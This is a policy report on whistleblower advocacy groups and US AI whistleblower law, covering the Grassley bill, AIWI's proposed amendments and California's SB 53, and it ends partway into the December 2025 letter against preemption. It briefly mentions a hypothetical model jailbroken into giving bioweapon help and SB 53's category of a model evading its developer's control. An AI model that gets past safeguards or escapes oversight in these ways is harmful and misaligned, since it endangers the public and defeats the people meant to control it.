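# Whistleblower advocacy groups on AI whistleblower legislation

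## The groups and the gap in the law they want closed

Whistleblower advocacy groups help people who report wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through their work. They also lobby for laws against retaliation, which means firing, demoting, blacklisting or suing someone for making such a report. The groups agree that Congress should pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (the Grassley bill), which would protect people who report dangers inside AI companies, and that states should keep their existing AI laws. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still pending in September 2026.

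The National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and Psst signed a letter to congressional leaders, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (December 2025). The letter supports the bill but opposes accepting preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, in exchange for passing it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) did not sign, though it supports the bill in its own papers. Its guide for lawmakers, *AI Whistleblowing Law* by Ganz and Koch (2026), recommends that new protections add to existing ones instead of replacing them, which is a narrower request than leaving all state AI laws alone. Whistleblower Aid does not appear to have published a view on the bill or preemption.

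### The five groups

The whistleblower lawyers Stephen Kohn, Michael Kohn and David Colapinto founded the National Whistleblower Center (NWC) in 1988 to draw attention to whistleblowers at the Comanche Peak nuclear power plant. According to NWC's *Mission & History*, its first big case challenged agreements that stopped nuclear workers from taking safety concerns to federal regulators, and the resulting precedents voided such agreements across the industry. NWC now lobbies for whistleblower statutes in many fields and calls passage of the Grassley bill "a central policy priority".

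Stephen Kohn is the unpaid chair of NWC's board. He also practices whistleblower law at Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which he co-founded in the same year as NWC, according to *National Whistleblower Center*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks advocacy groups. The firm campaigns for the bill under its own name in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, and Kohn has represented anonymous AI whistleblowers. He has a financial interest in the bill because a new right to sue brings lawyers new cases, and a losing employer would have to pay the whistleblower's legal fees. But the bill offers no cash awards to whistleblowers, according to NWC's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and award cases are a major part of Kohn's practice.

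In 1977 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-of-centre think tank, launched the Government Accountability Project (GAP), the oldest of the five groups. GAP gives whistleblowers legal support, shows them how to preserve evidence safely, and connects them with law firms, journalists and other non-profits. It co-founded the Whistleblower International Network, to which AIWI's German host organisation belongs. Stronger statutes would help the people GAP advises, so it too argues partly on behalf of its own clients.

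Jennifer Gibson, Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras started Psst, a much younger group, in September 2024. In January 2025, TIME reported, it opened a "safe", an online deposit box where technology and government insiders can leave information. A deposit can be a fragment, such as one suspicious line of code. Psst then tries to match people with related concerns so they can come forward as a group, which makes each of them harder to identify. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reported that Psst had five employees and a network of lawyers who work free or for a share of any award. Its funding comes from a private technology foundation and individual donors. Psst's *About US* lists Mary Inman as a founding board member. She is a partner at the law firm Whistleblower Partners, which signed the December 2025 letter in its own right.

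AIWI, formerly called OAISIS, is the only one of the five that works solely on AI. Karl Koch founded it in Berlin in early 2024, after consulting more than 100 governance researchers and insiders, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. The German non-profit Whistleblower Netzwerk hosts it. Its best-known service, Third Opinion, lets insiders anonymously ask an independent expert a question without revealing confidential information, which helps those unsure whether a worry is serious. AIWI also runs a directory of lawyers and support groups, offers grants for legal defence, and campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It advises some of those companies on their internal reporting channels.

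John Napier Tye and his lawyer Mark Zaid founded Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit legal practice, in September 2017 (Washingtonian, 2017). Tye had worked at the State Department and objected to how the National Security Agency collected Americans' communications. He raised the matter through official channels and paid $13,000 for legal representation. Whistleblower Aid now represents clients for free unless they win a monetary award. According to AIWI's directory entry *Whistleblower Aid*, roughly half of the group's cases involve technology, including Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook and Peiter Zatko's about security at Twitter.

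Whistleblower Aid has no public record on AI legislation. Its home page mentions no AI bill, and no statement by the group or its leaders can be found on the Grassley bill, preemption, or SB 53, the frontier AI law that California adopted in September 2025. It was not among the endorsers named in the Grassley bill's May 2025 announcement, and it did not sign the December letter. This silence does not imply opposition, since AIWI supports the bill and did not sign the letter either. The nearest thing to a stated view is the directory's answer to why the group cares about AI whistleblowing, which calls AI "a critical technology that deserves the public's eye".

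According to the same entry, the group does not take cases where no law-breaking is suspected. An AI worker who wants to report a danger that breaks no law may therefore have to look for help elsewhere. This rule covers which clients the group accepts and does not indicate which laws it would support.

### What existing law protects

A disclosure is protected if a statute bars retaliation against the person who makes it. Each statute defines protected disclosures by who makes the report, what it is about and who receives it. When AI workers are not protected, the reason is most often the subject of their report.

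No single federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, and no federal whistleblower statute is specific to AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of federal statutes for particular industries and subjects, state statutes, and doctrines that judges have developed case by case. Congress covered nuclear workers in 1978, airline workers in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010, according to the National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*, an AIWI article in Tech Policy Press, argues that financial whistleblower law came in response to crises such as Enron.

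The laws that do exist differ on whether a report of danger counts when nobody has broken a law.

| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of publicly traded companies | No: fraud and breaches of securities law |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report financial misconduct to federal market regulators | No |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Public and private employees in California | No: violations of a law or regulation |
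| New York's whistleblower law | Employees in New York | Yes, if it threatens public health or safety |
| Illinois's whistleblower law | Employees in Illinois | Yes, if it threatens employees, public health or safety |
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal employees | Yes, if it threatens public health or safety |
| Federal Railroad Safety Act | Railway employees | Yes, if it is a hazardous safety or security condition |

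The law for federal employees requires a reasonable belief in a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and Illinois uses nearly the same words. The railway statute requires only a good-faith report of a hazard, as the Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) note. So protecting reports of dangers that break no law is an established practice in American law. AI workers mostly miss out because most companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have their headquarters in California, where the general whistleblower law covers only reports of violations. That law is strong in other respects, since it covers reports made inside the company as well as to government and bars company policies against whistleblowing.

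Ganz and Koch recommend New York's standard as the model for AI laws. *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (Laguerre, 2026) describes a portal the state has since opened, through which Attorney General Letitia James invites AI workers to report unsafe conduct in confidence. The portal does not itself protect workers from dismissal.

Judge-made law offers a weaker fallback. Most states bar employers from firing someone for a reason that violates public policy. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from Psst and AIWI, counts 44 such states, while the December 2025 letter counts 47. Wilson and colleagues write that courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation, so an AI worker who reports a danger that breaks no statute may still be unprotected. The Institute for Law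 & AI is less categorical, but finds the outcome hard to predict even with a lawyer's help.

Contracts and trade secret law narrow the protection further. Employers can ask staff to sign broad non-disclosure agreements. A court may refuse to enforce one against a genuine whistleblower, but few employees will want to test that. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

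### An engineer and a lawful release

Suppose an engineer at a California AI company builds the software that serves a new model to customers. The engineer sees internal test results showing that, with a little jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's safeguards), the model gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and no law forbids the release. The engineer writes to the state attorney general and loses their job. The Institute for Law & AI uses a very similar example.

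Sarbanes-Oxley helps only if the company is publicly traded and the engineer can present the danger as a fraud or a breach of securities law. Section 1102.5 does not apply, because the engineer has reported no violation. A claim for dismissal against public policy might succeed. The trade secret immunity does not apply, so the company could sue over the test results. SB 53 would probably protect a colleague whose job is to assess such risks. Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared SB 53 with the Grassley bill, says it is unclear which other employees qualify. An engineer outside the safety team probably does not. An engineer who made the same report in the company's New York office would have a good claim under New York law.

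The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, and that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. These are reasons to keep the protection narrow, but they mainly concern disclosure to competitors or the public. The engineer wrote to a government office, and the Institute suggests that lawmakers could limit protection to such reports. Wilson and colleagues add that the finding of a serious risk may not be a trade secret, even where the testing method is. They also say there are few examples of whistleblowers harming a company by revealing its secrets, though they give no count.

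### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Mainly specialists paid attention to the gap until 2024, when news broke of the papers OpenAI gave to departing employees. Employees who refused to sign broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms would lose their vested equity, the shares in the company they had already earned. The non-disparagement terms, a promise not to criticise the company, would have lasted for life and covered even criticism based entirely on public facts.

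Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI, declined to sign. The equity he put at risk was worth nearly $2 million according to AIWI and about $1.7 million according to Gantt. OpenAI apologised once the terms became public and promised to drop them from future contracts. Wilson and colleagues were not satisfied. OpenAI had said that it did not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies, but they could not tell whether this was a promise not to punish such disclosures, and it did not appear to cover disclosures to Congress.

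Kokotajlo's public account of the refusal started the conversations that led to an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on June 4, 2024. It had thirteen signers, eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). They argued that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", a passage Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quoted that day. The signers asked companies to commit to principles and did not propose a statute, but they pointed out that ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Advocates of legislation have cited the letter ever since.

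Thirteen signers cannot show how common the fear of retaliation is. Wilson and colleagues also quote an AI employee who reported in an anonymous AIWI survey having "no knowledge of available whistleblower mechanisms" in government and believed that using them would have breached a confidentiality agreement. They give no sample size or percentages for the survey, so readers can't tell how common such answers were.

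In July 2024 OpenAI employees used existing law to complain to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose rules forbid companies to impede reports to the agency. The complaint, which Kohn's firm publicised in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI* (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, 2024), alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff seek the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and waive the awards that Congress intended for whistleblowers. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn Attorney for Confidential AI Whistleblower*, Kohn (2024) said the effort was about safety and "not about halting or destroying the development of AI".

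According to Wilson and colleagues, who described the case as unresolved in June 2025, the complaint also treated broken safety promises as a fraud on investors. They point out that under this theory, employees who reported the same danger at a company that had never made a public safety commitment would have no protection, because the company would not have misled anyone.

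## Support for the federal bill and the changes AIWI wants

Under the Grassley bill, AI workers could report a danger itself and would no longer have to present it as a fraud on investors.

### What the bill protects

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. The bill would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing them for a protected disclosure. It defines "employer" as almost any business that pays someone for work, so a bank that uses AI to approve loans would have the same duties as a company that builds frontier models.

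The bill protects disclosures about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system. For example, an engineer could report finding a new model's files on a poorly secured server. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI poses a substantial and specific danger to national security or to the public's health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI considers the protection for reports of danger the bill's most important feature, and finds that the bill meets almost all the criteria in the institute's design guide.

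To be protected, workers need only a reasonable belief that they have seen a vulnerability or a violation. They do not have to prove that anyone broke a law, Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. But the bill protects only "lawful" acts, so a worker who broke into a colleague's account to gather evidence might lose its protection.

The report can go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It can also go to the worker's supervisor, or to someone else at the company who the worker reasonably believes can investigate or fix the problem. The bill does not mention journalists or the public.

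The engineer in the earlier example, who lost a job after warning that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, would have a much stronger claim under this bill. But the bill may not cover the warning, because the engineer sent it to a state attorney general. The bill's "Attorney General" is presumably the federal one, and it is unclear whether "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" includes state offices. A letter to a member of Congress would be safer.

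A whistleblower who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The bill borrows its burdens of proof from the statute for airline workers. The whistleblower must show that the report was probably a "contributing factor" in the punishment, meaning that it played some part, even if there were other reasons. To defend itself, the employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. If the whistleblower had also missed deadlines, for instance, the company would need strong evidence that it would have fired them for that alone. Ganz and Koch call this two-step test best practice.

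If the Secretary of Labor does not decide within 180 days, the whistleblower can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill applies the airline statute's burdens of proof to complaints at the Labor Department but does not repeat them for lawsuits, so employers may dispute which test a court should use.

Under the federal bill, a whistleblower who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not require arbitration, a private hearing outside the courts, before the whistleblower seeks relief.

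### Who supports it

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version. The National Whistleblower Center (NWC) and the Government Accountability Project endorsed it that month. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* quotes Stephen Kohn as saying, on NWC's behalf, that the risks of AI misuse "demand that Congress immediately act and pass this urgently needed law".

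Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, argues mainly from precedent. It says that modern anti-fraud and public safety laws, including those on food safety, money laundering and tax, all contain similar protections. This is a good answer to the objection that the bill singles out AI companies. The firm also notes that whistleblowers' tips led to nearly $53 billion of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, or about 70%. That figure is weaker support for this bill, because the main federal fraud statute pays whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, and the Grassley bill pays nothing. The National Whistleblower Center explains that Congress typically offers awards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI.

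In June 2025, twenty-two groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee responsible for the bill. NWC, the Government Accountability Project and Psst signed, alongside technology, labour and consumer groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology and the National Employment Law Project. AIWI and Whistleblower Aid did not sign. In the passage that Senator Grassley's office published, the signers argued that insiders have warned of technological risks before regulators did, "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal". They mentioned engineers who had exposed the release of powerful models without proper safeguards, but did not name a case.

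The Government Accountability Project and Psst have commented on the bill mostly in joint letters. Both also signed the December 2025 letter against preemption, which Transparency International U.S. (2025) posted. Neither appears to have published its own analysis of the bill's clauses, and neither has a known position on AIWI's proposed amendments.

### The changes AIWI wants

AIWI, working with a think tank called the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, has published the most detailed assessment of the bill by any of the five groups. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill and write that it already does most of what a strong law should do, but they propose a dozen amendments.

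The first change would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". The law for federal employees protects reports of a substantial and specific danger regardless of how anyone responded to it, and courts have interpreted that standard for three decades. Gitau and colleagues argue that the Grassley bill would require whistleblowers to establish both the danger and the poor response. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so an employer could point to any measure, however superficial, and argue that the whistleblower had no protection. If the engineer's company had added a weak filter before releasing the model, the case might depend on whether the filter was good enough, which is what the engineer was disputing.

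The burden is somewhat lighter than this suggests, because a reasonable belief that the company failed to respond would be enough. But read literally, the bill might not protect a worker who tells a manager about a newly discovered danger, because the company has not yet had a chance to deal with it. That first report gives the company the most time to act. Deleting the phrase would solve both problems.

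AIWI also wants the bill to cover breaches of state AI law. Congress has passed few AI laws, so a researcher who reported a breach of SB 53 would usually have no claim under the federal statute. The amendment would protect such reports and add state regulators and attorneys general to the list of recipients, which would settle the doubt about the engineer's letter. Contractors, and staff in states with weaker laws, would gain more than employees in California, where the state's general whistleblower law already protects reports of violations.

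#### Outside evaluators

AI companies let independent organisations test their models before release, often through unpaid partnerships. The testers may learn that a company reported its results selectively or released a model despite alarming findings. But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it would not stop an AI company from retaliating against testers it doesn't pay. AIWI wants the bill to protect anyone whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

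Gitau and colleagues cite a precedent from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy wrote the act's whistleblower section, then protested that the Labor Department was reading it too narrowly. The department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress widened the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries.

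Three of the same authors went further in an August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press, calling for protection for unpaid academics and for red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. A company cannot fire these people, but it can suspend their accounts. They concede that breaking a company's terms of service can be a fair reason to lose access. Courts would therefore have to decide whether a company suspended a researcher for breaking the rules or for finding something embarrassing, and red-teaming can involve conduct the rules forbid.

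#### Equity and visas

Engineers at Anthropic have a median pay of about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. The bill would double a whistleblower's lost back pay but does not mention shares. Gitau and colleagues think a whistleblower could probably recover vested shares under the current wording. Recovering unvested shares is less certain, because courts have often treated their value as speculative. The amendment would name equity as part of back pay. The Tech Policy Press article suggests a sentence that would also make it retaliation to take equity back, as OpenAI threatened to do to Daniel Kokotajlo.

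Many AI workers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so losing a job can also force them to leave the country. AIWI wants the law to treat the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation if a report prompted it. A worker who made a credible case could stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while the complaint was pending. Gitau and colleagues stress that this help has to arrive before the case ends, because a worker who has already left gains little from winning. The proposal would probably be one of the hardest to pass, since it would draw a whistleblower bill into the debate over immigration.

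#### Fines and contracts

The bill makes employers compensate whistleblowers but does not impose fines. Gitau and colleagues argue that a payout of $600,000 means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. They propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which would be up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They also propose fines of up to $10,000 for individuals.

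Such fines make sense for the AI companies that AIWI has in mind, but the bill's definition of an employer is much wider. A supermarket chain with $100 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $1 billion for demoting one employee who reported unlawful use of scheduling software. The Secretary of Labor could set a much lower fine, but Congress might prefer to limit the revenue-based fines to companies that develop frontier models.

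AIWI would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, punishable by up to one year in prison, or five years if the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger. AI workers most need protection when they report such dangers, so the longer sentence could apply in many of the most important cases. Gitau and colleagues expect the threat of prison to deter managers and do not expect many prosecutions.

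AIWI also wants to amend the bill to ban contract terms that could reasonably be understood to forbid protected reports, even if the company never enforces them. The bill would stop a company from using a non-disclosure agreement to defeat a whistleblower's claim, but this helps only people who have already spoken up. Others may stay silent because they do not know that their agreement is unenforceable.

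The model for the ban is the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which OpenAI employees invoked in their 2024 complaint. Tech Policy Press reports that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty, but that companies still write agreements the rule prohibits. A ban would give a regulator grounds to act without waiting for a whistleblower, but its effect would depend on how often the regulator enforced it.

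The remaining employment amendments are more routine. One would create a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer showed otherwise, as California law already does. Others would let whistleblowers keep their jobs while a case is under way, and protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be unlawful or who help a colleague make a report.

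### Whether to protect reports to the public

AIWI's July 2026 documents differ on whether US law should protect public disclosures, such as going to the press. Ganz and Koch's best-practice guide notes that international standards protect them when a danger is urgent or nobody has dealt with the wrongdoing, but it does not recommend this protection for the United States because it would be "unprecedented". The bill analysis, which Ganz and Koch also co-wrote, recommends the protection while acknowledging that it would be unprecedented.

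Under the analysis's proposal, workers could go public in any of three situations:

- They had already reported through official channels, and nobody took adequate action within a reasonable time.
- They reasonably believed that there was an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- They reasonably believed that an official report would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

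Classified information would stay outside the protection.

Neither document explains the difference. The guide advises lawmakers on AI whistleblower law in general, while the analysis lists improvements to one bill, so AIWI may have been more ambitious in the analysis. Public disclosure does not seem to be a priority for AIWI, since it is not among the three gaps in the current bills that the August article names.

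The claim that such protection is unprecedented is broadly right for private companies but not for federal employees. The law covering federal employees, from which the bill takes its danger standard, can protect disclosures to the press. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on overnight flights.

The third condition is the weakest part of the proposal. Whistleblower laws are usually needed because workers fear retaliation, so many workers could reasonably say they expected it and go straight to the press. Gitau and colleagues want official channels to remain the default, and removing the words about retaliation would serve that aim better.

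### Objections to the bill

OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* asks legislators to weigh trade secrets against the value of disclosures. Trade secrets are a fairly weak objection to the bill as written, because it protects only reports made to the government or inside the company. AIWI's proposal on public disclosure would make the objection stronger.

A harder objection is that whistleblowers can only pass on a warning. If a danger breaks no law, the official who hears about it may have no power to stop it. Ganz and Koch accept that an agency with the power to act is as important as the protections. They cite research finding that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits, but fraud is already illegal and investigators know what to do about it. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how useful a report would be when the danger is lawful.

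Supporters can reply that managers may fix a problem once they hear of it, and that Congress can write new laws in response to what it learns. Gitau and colleagues go further and suggest that public disclosure could be an alternative to "burdensome" regulation, because companies could innovate freely until an insider raised the alarm. That would be a risky substitute, because it would work only if someone noticed the danger in time and was willing to speak, and if the public could then make the company change course.

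### The bill in Congress

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he cannot schedule a vote on it himself. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also proposed what Tech Policy Press describes as "nearly identical" protections in an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. Sponsors often attach other measures to that bill because Congress treats it as must-pass.

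The Tech Policy Press article says the amendment extends protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers independent contractors. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists amendment 6115 by the two senators, presumably the same one, but doesn't describe its subject. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which leaves it available for later debate.

That debate had not happened by mid-September. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026) reports that the House passed its own defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. The Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up its version, short of the 60 votes it usually needs to begin debate. POGO expected that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only its committee's text. In that case, negotiators would have to add the Grassley–Coons amendment themselves, because it was proposed as a change to that text on the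 Senate floor.

In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. By early December there was no sign of a final text, and no confirmation that it would include the amendment. The original bill had not yet received a vote either. An article in the National Law Review had called it critical to pass an AI whistleblower law in the current Congress, which ends on January 3, 2027. If neither measure passes by then, both will lapse and their sponsors will have to start again.

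## California's SB 53 and whether federal law should override state law

The Grassley bill is pending in Congress, but California already protects some AI workers who report dangers that aren't illegal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

Most of SB 53 is about transparency. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

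### What employees may report

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code 1102.5, which SB 53 leaves in place, protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53. An engineer who finds that a large developer is ignoring its published safety plan can now report it to the state attorney general with this protection. Before SB 53, ignoring the plan might not have been illegal. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch co-wrote for the Institute for Law & AI, counts this protection as one of SB 53's main gains.

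Only covered employees, those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, lists three kinds of incident that count:

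- A model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- A model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- A model evades the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large it is. Nor do several smaller incidents that together harm hundreds of people.

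It is unclear how many employees SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. LawAI notes that the definition of a critical safety incident includes some thefts of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A broad reading would therefore cover anyone working on information security, while a narrow one would cover only the people on the safety team who handle catastrophic risks. A court may have to settle the question, but an employee considering a report has to decide before then.

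SB 53 protects covered employees who report a foreseeable catastrophic risk before it harms anyone. The San Francisco Public Press misreads the law when it describes it as mostly protecting reports made after someone has been hurt. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, but that list determines which employees are covered, not what they can report.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the whistleblower every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except for any director accused in a report. The channel is flawed because employees may use it if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have "reasonable cause" for that belief. An employee with an honest but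 poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. A $10,000 fine is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Lawsuits are a bigger deterrent, because a whistleblower who wins can recover legal fees and a judge can order the company to stop retaliating during the case.

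### How the bill narrowed

In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), then called OAISIS, supported State Senator Scott Wiener's first draft of the bill "even in its current form". The March 2025 version protected any employee of a covered developer who reported a risk to more than 100 people or a risk of more than $1 billion in damage (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025).

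AIWI asked legislators to strengthen the bill by lowering the harm threshold and protecting reports of any sufficiently large harm, whatever its cause. Its example was a model mismanaging an electricity grid, a harm that fitted none of the bill's listed categories. It also wanted protection for whistleblowers who go public in urgent cases, and penalties in proportion to the damage that silence could cause. AIWI argued that a wider law would place little burden on companies, since they would only have to inform employees of their rights and not retaliate.

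Legislators later halved the threshold to 50 people but narrowed the bill in other ways. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reported that amendments in early September had removed contractors, leaving red-teamers and auditors unprotected. The amendments also tightened several definitions and excluded risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Luskin (2025) objects in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that such activity can be very dangerous, citing the atomic tests in Nevada.

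The Signals Network, a non-profit that represents technology whistleblowers and had supported an early draft, told the Public Press that the narrowing was "concerning". Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the change. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, said that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law "in an unfair way", and that companies had legitimate worries about their trade secrets.

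Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, so including them would have protected many more people. But the trade secrets argument is as weak here as it is against the Grassley bill, because neither SB 53 nor that bill protects reports to the public or to competitors. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law.

It is unclear who asked for the changes. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). Wiener told the Public Press he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the organisations involved.

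The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still opposed the result, writing that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective and that the state's existing protection for reports of illegal acts was clear and sufficient. A threshold of 50 people can be harder to apply, even though it looks more precise, because a researcher may have good evidence that a model is dangerous but no way to estimate how many people it would hurt.

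After the bill passed, Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, praised the "unprecedented rights" it gave employees but regretted that legislators had cut protections for outside evaluators at the last minute. They also thought the bill put too much of the burden of revealing dangers on employees. Companies must summarise their risk assessments but do not have to report a specific new danger before it causes harm, so employees may have to risk their careers to reveal it. LawAI's assessment likewise calls the whistleblower provisions only a "partial success".

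Both pieces discuss whether the state could act on a report. In an AIWI survey of employees at frontier AI companies, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people answered. They hope SB 53 will push California to hire more experts, and note that the attorney general's office has begun recruiting one.

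There is no sign that the National Whistleblower Center (NWC), the Government Accountability Project or Psst endorsed SB 53 while it was before the legislature. None of them is on the supporter lists from the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) or the Assembly committee that September. AIWI is also missing from all three lists despite its published support, so the lists are incomplete. The three groups praised the law's protection for reports of catastrophic risk in their December 2025 letter, after the bill had passed.

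#### The compute threshold

AIWI also objected to basing coverage on how much computing power a company has used. The first draft applied to developers that had trained a model with at least $100 million of computing. AIWI warned that training would get cheaper, so dangerous models could fall below the threshold. The final law replaced the dollar figure with 10^26 operations.

Later evidence partly supports AIWI's position. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

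SB 53's compute threshold matters less for whistleblowers than it seems to, because a single model above it makes a company a frontier developer, and the company's covered employees can then report catastrophic risks from any of its foundation models, including smaller ones. But the company owes no transparency report for a model below the threshold, so other employees have fewer violations to report. The law doesn't cover a company whose models are all below the threshold. It also doesn't cover specialised biology models, which AIWI had asked it to include, because it defines foundation models as general-purpose.

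### An evaluator who finds a risk to 30 people

Suppose an outside evaluator tests a new model for a large frontier developer and finds that the model could help an attacker make enough of a chemical weapon to kill about 30 people. The developer ignores the finding and releases the model, which breaks no law. The evaluator tells a member of Congress, and the developer cancels the evaluator's contract.

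SB 53 would not protect the evaluator, because the evaluator is not an employee and 30 deaths is below the law's threshold. The report may also have gone to a recipient the law does not cover, since it is unclear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". Even a member of the developer's own safety team would be protected for reporting this danger only if the company had also broken the law, for instance by misdescribing the test results in its transparency report.

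The Grassley bill has no minimum number of victims and lists members of Congress as recipients of disclosures. A risk of 30 deaths could well be a substantial and specific danger, and ignoring it would be a failure to respond. An evaluator whom the developer paid directly as an independent contractor would therefore have a good claim, but an unpaid evaluator would not. It is uncertain whether an employee of a separate testing firm would have one, because the developer pays the firm and not the evaluator. AIWI's proposed amendment on outside evaluators would fill this gap.

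### The December 2025 letter

Many members of Congress and technology companies want a national AI law to replace state laws such as SB 53. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By late November, supporters of preemption were trying to add it to the annual defense bill. According to MacKenzie's *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption*, NWC organised a letter opposing this attempt. The signers sent it to congressional leaders on December 2.

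In *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, they make three claims about what preemption would do:

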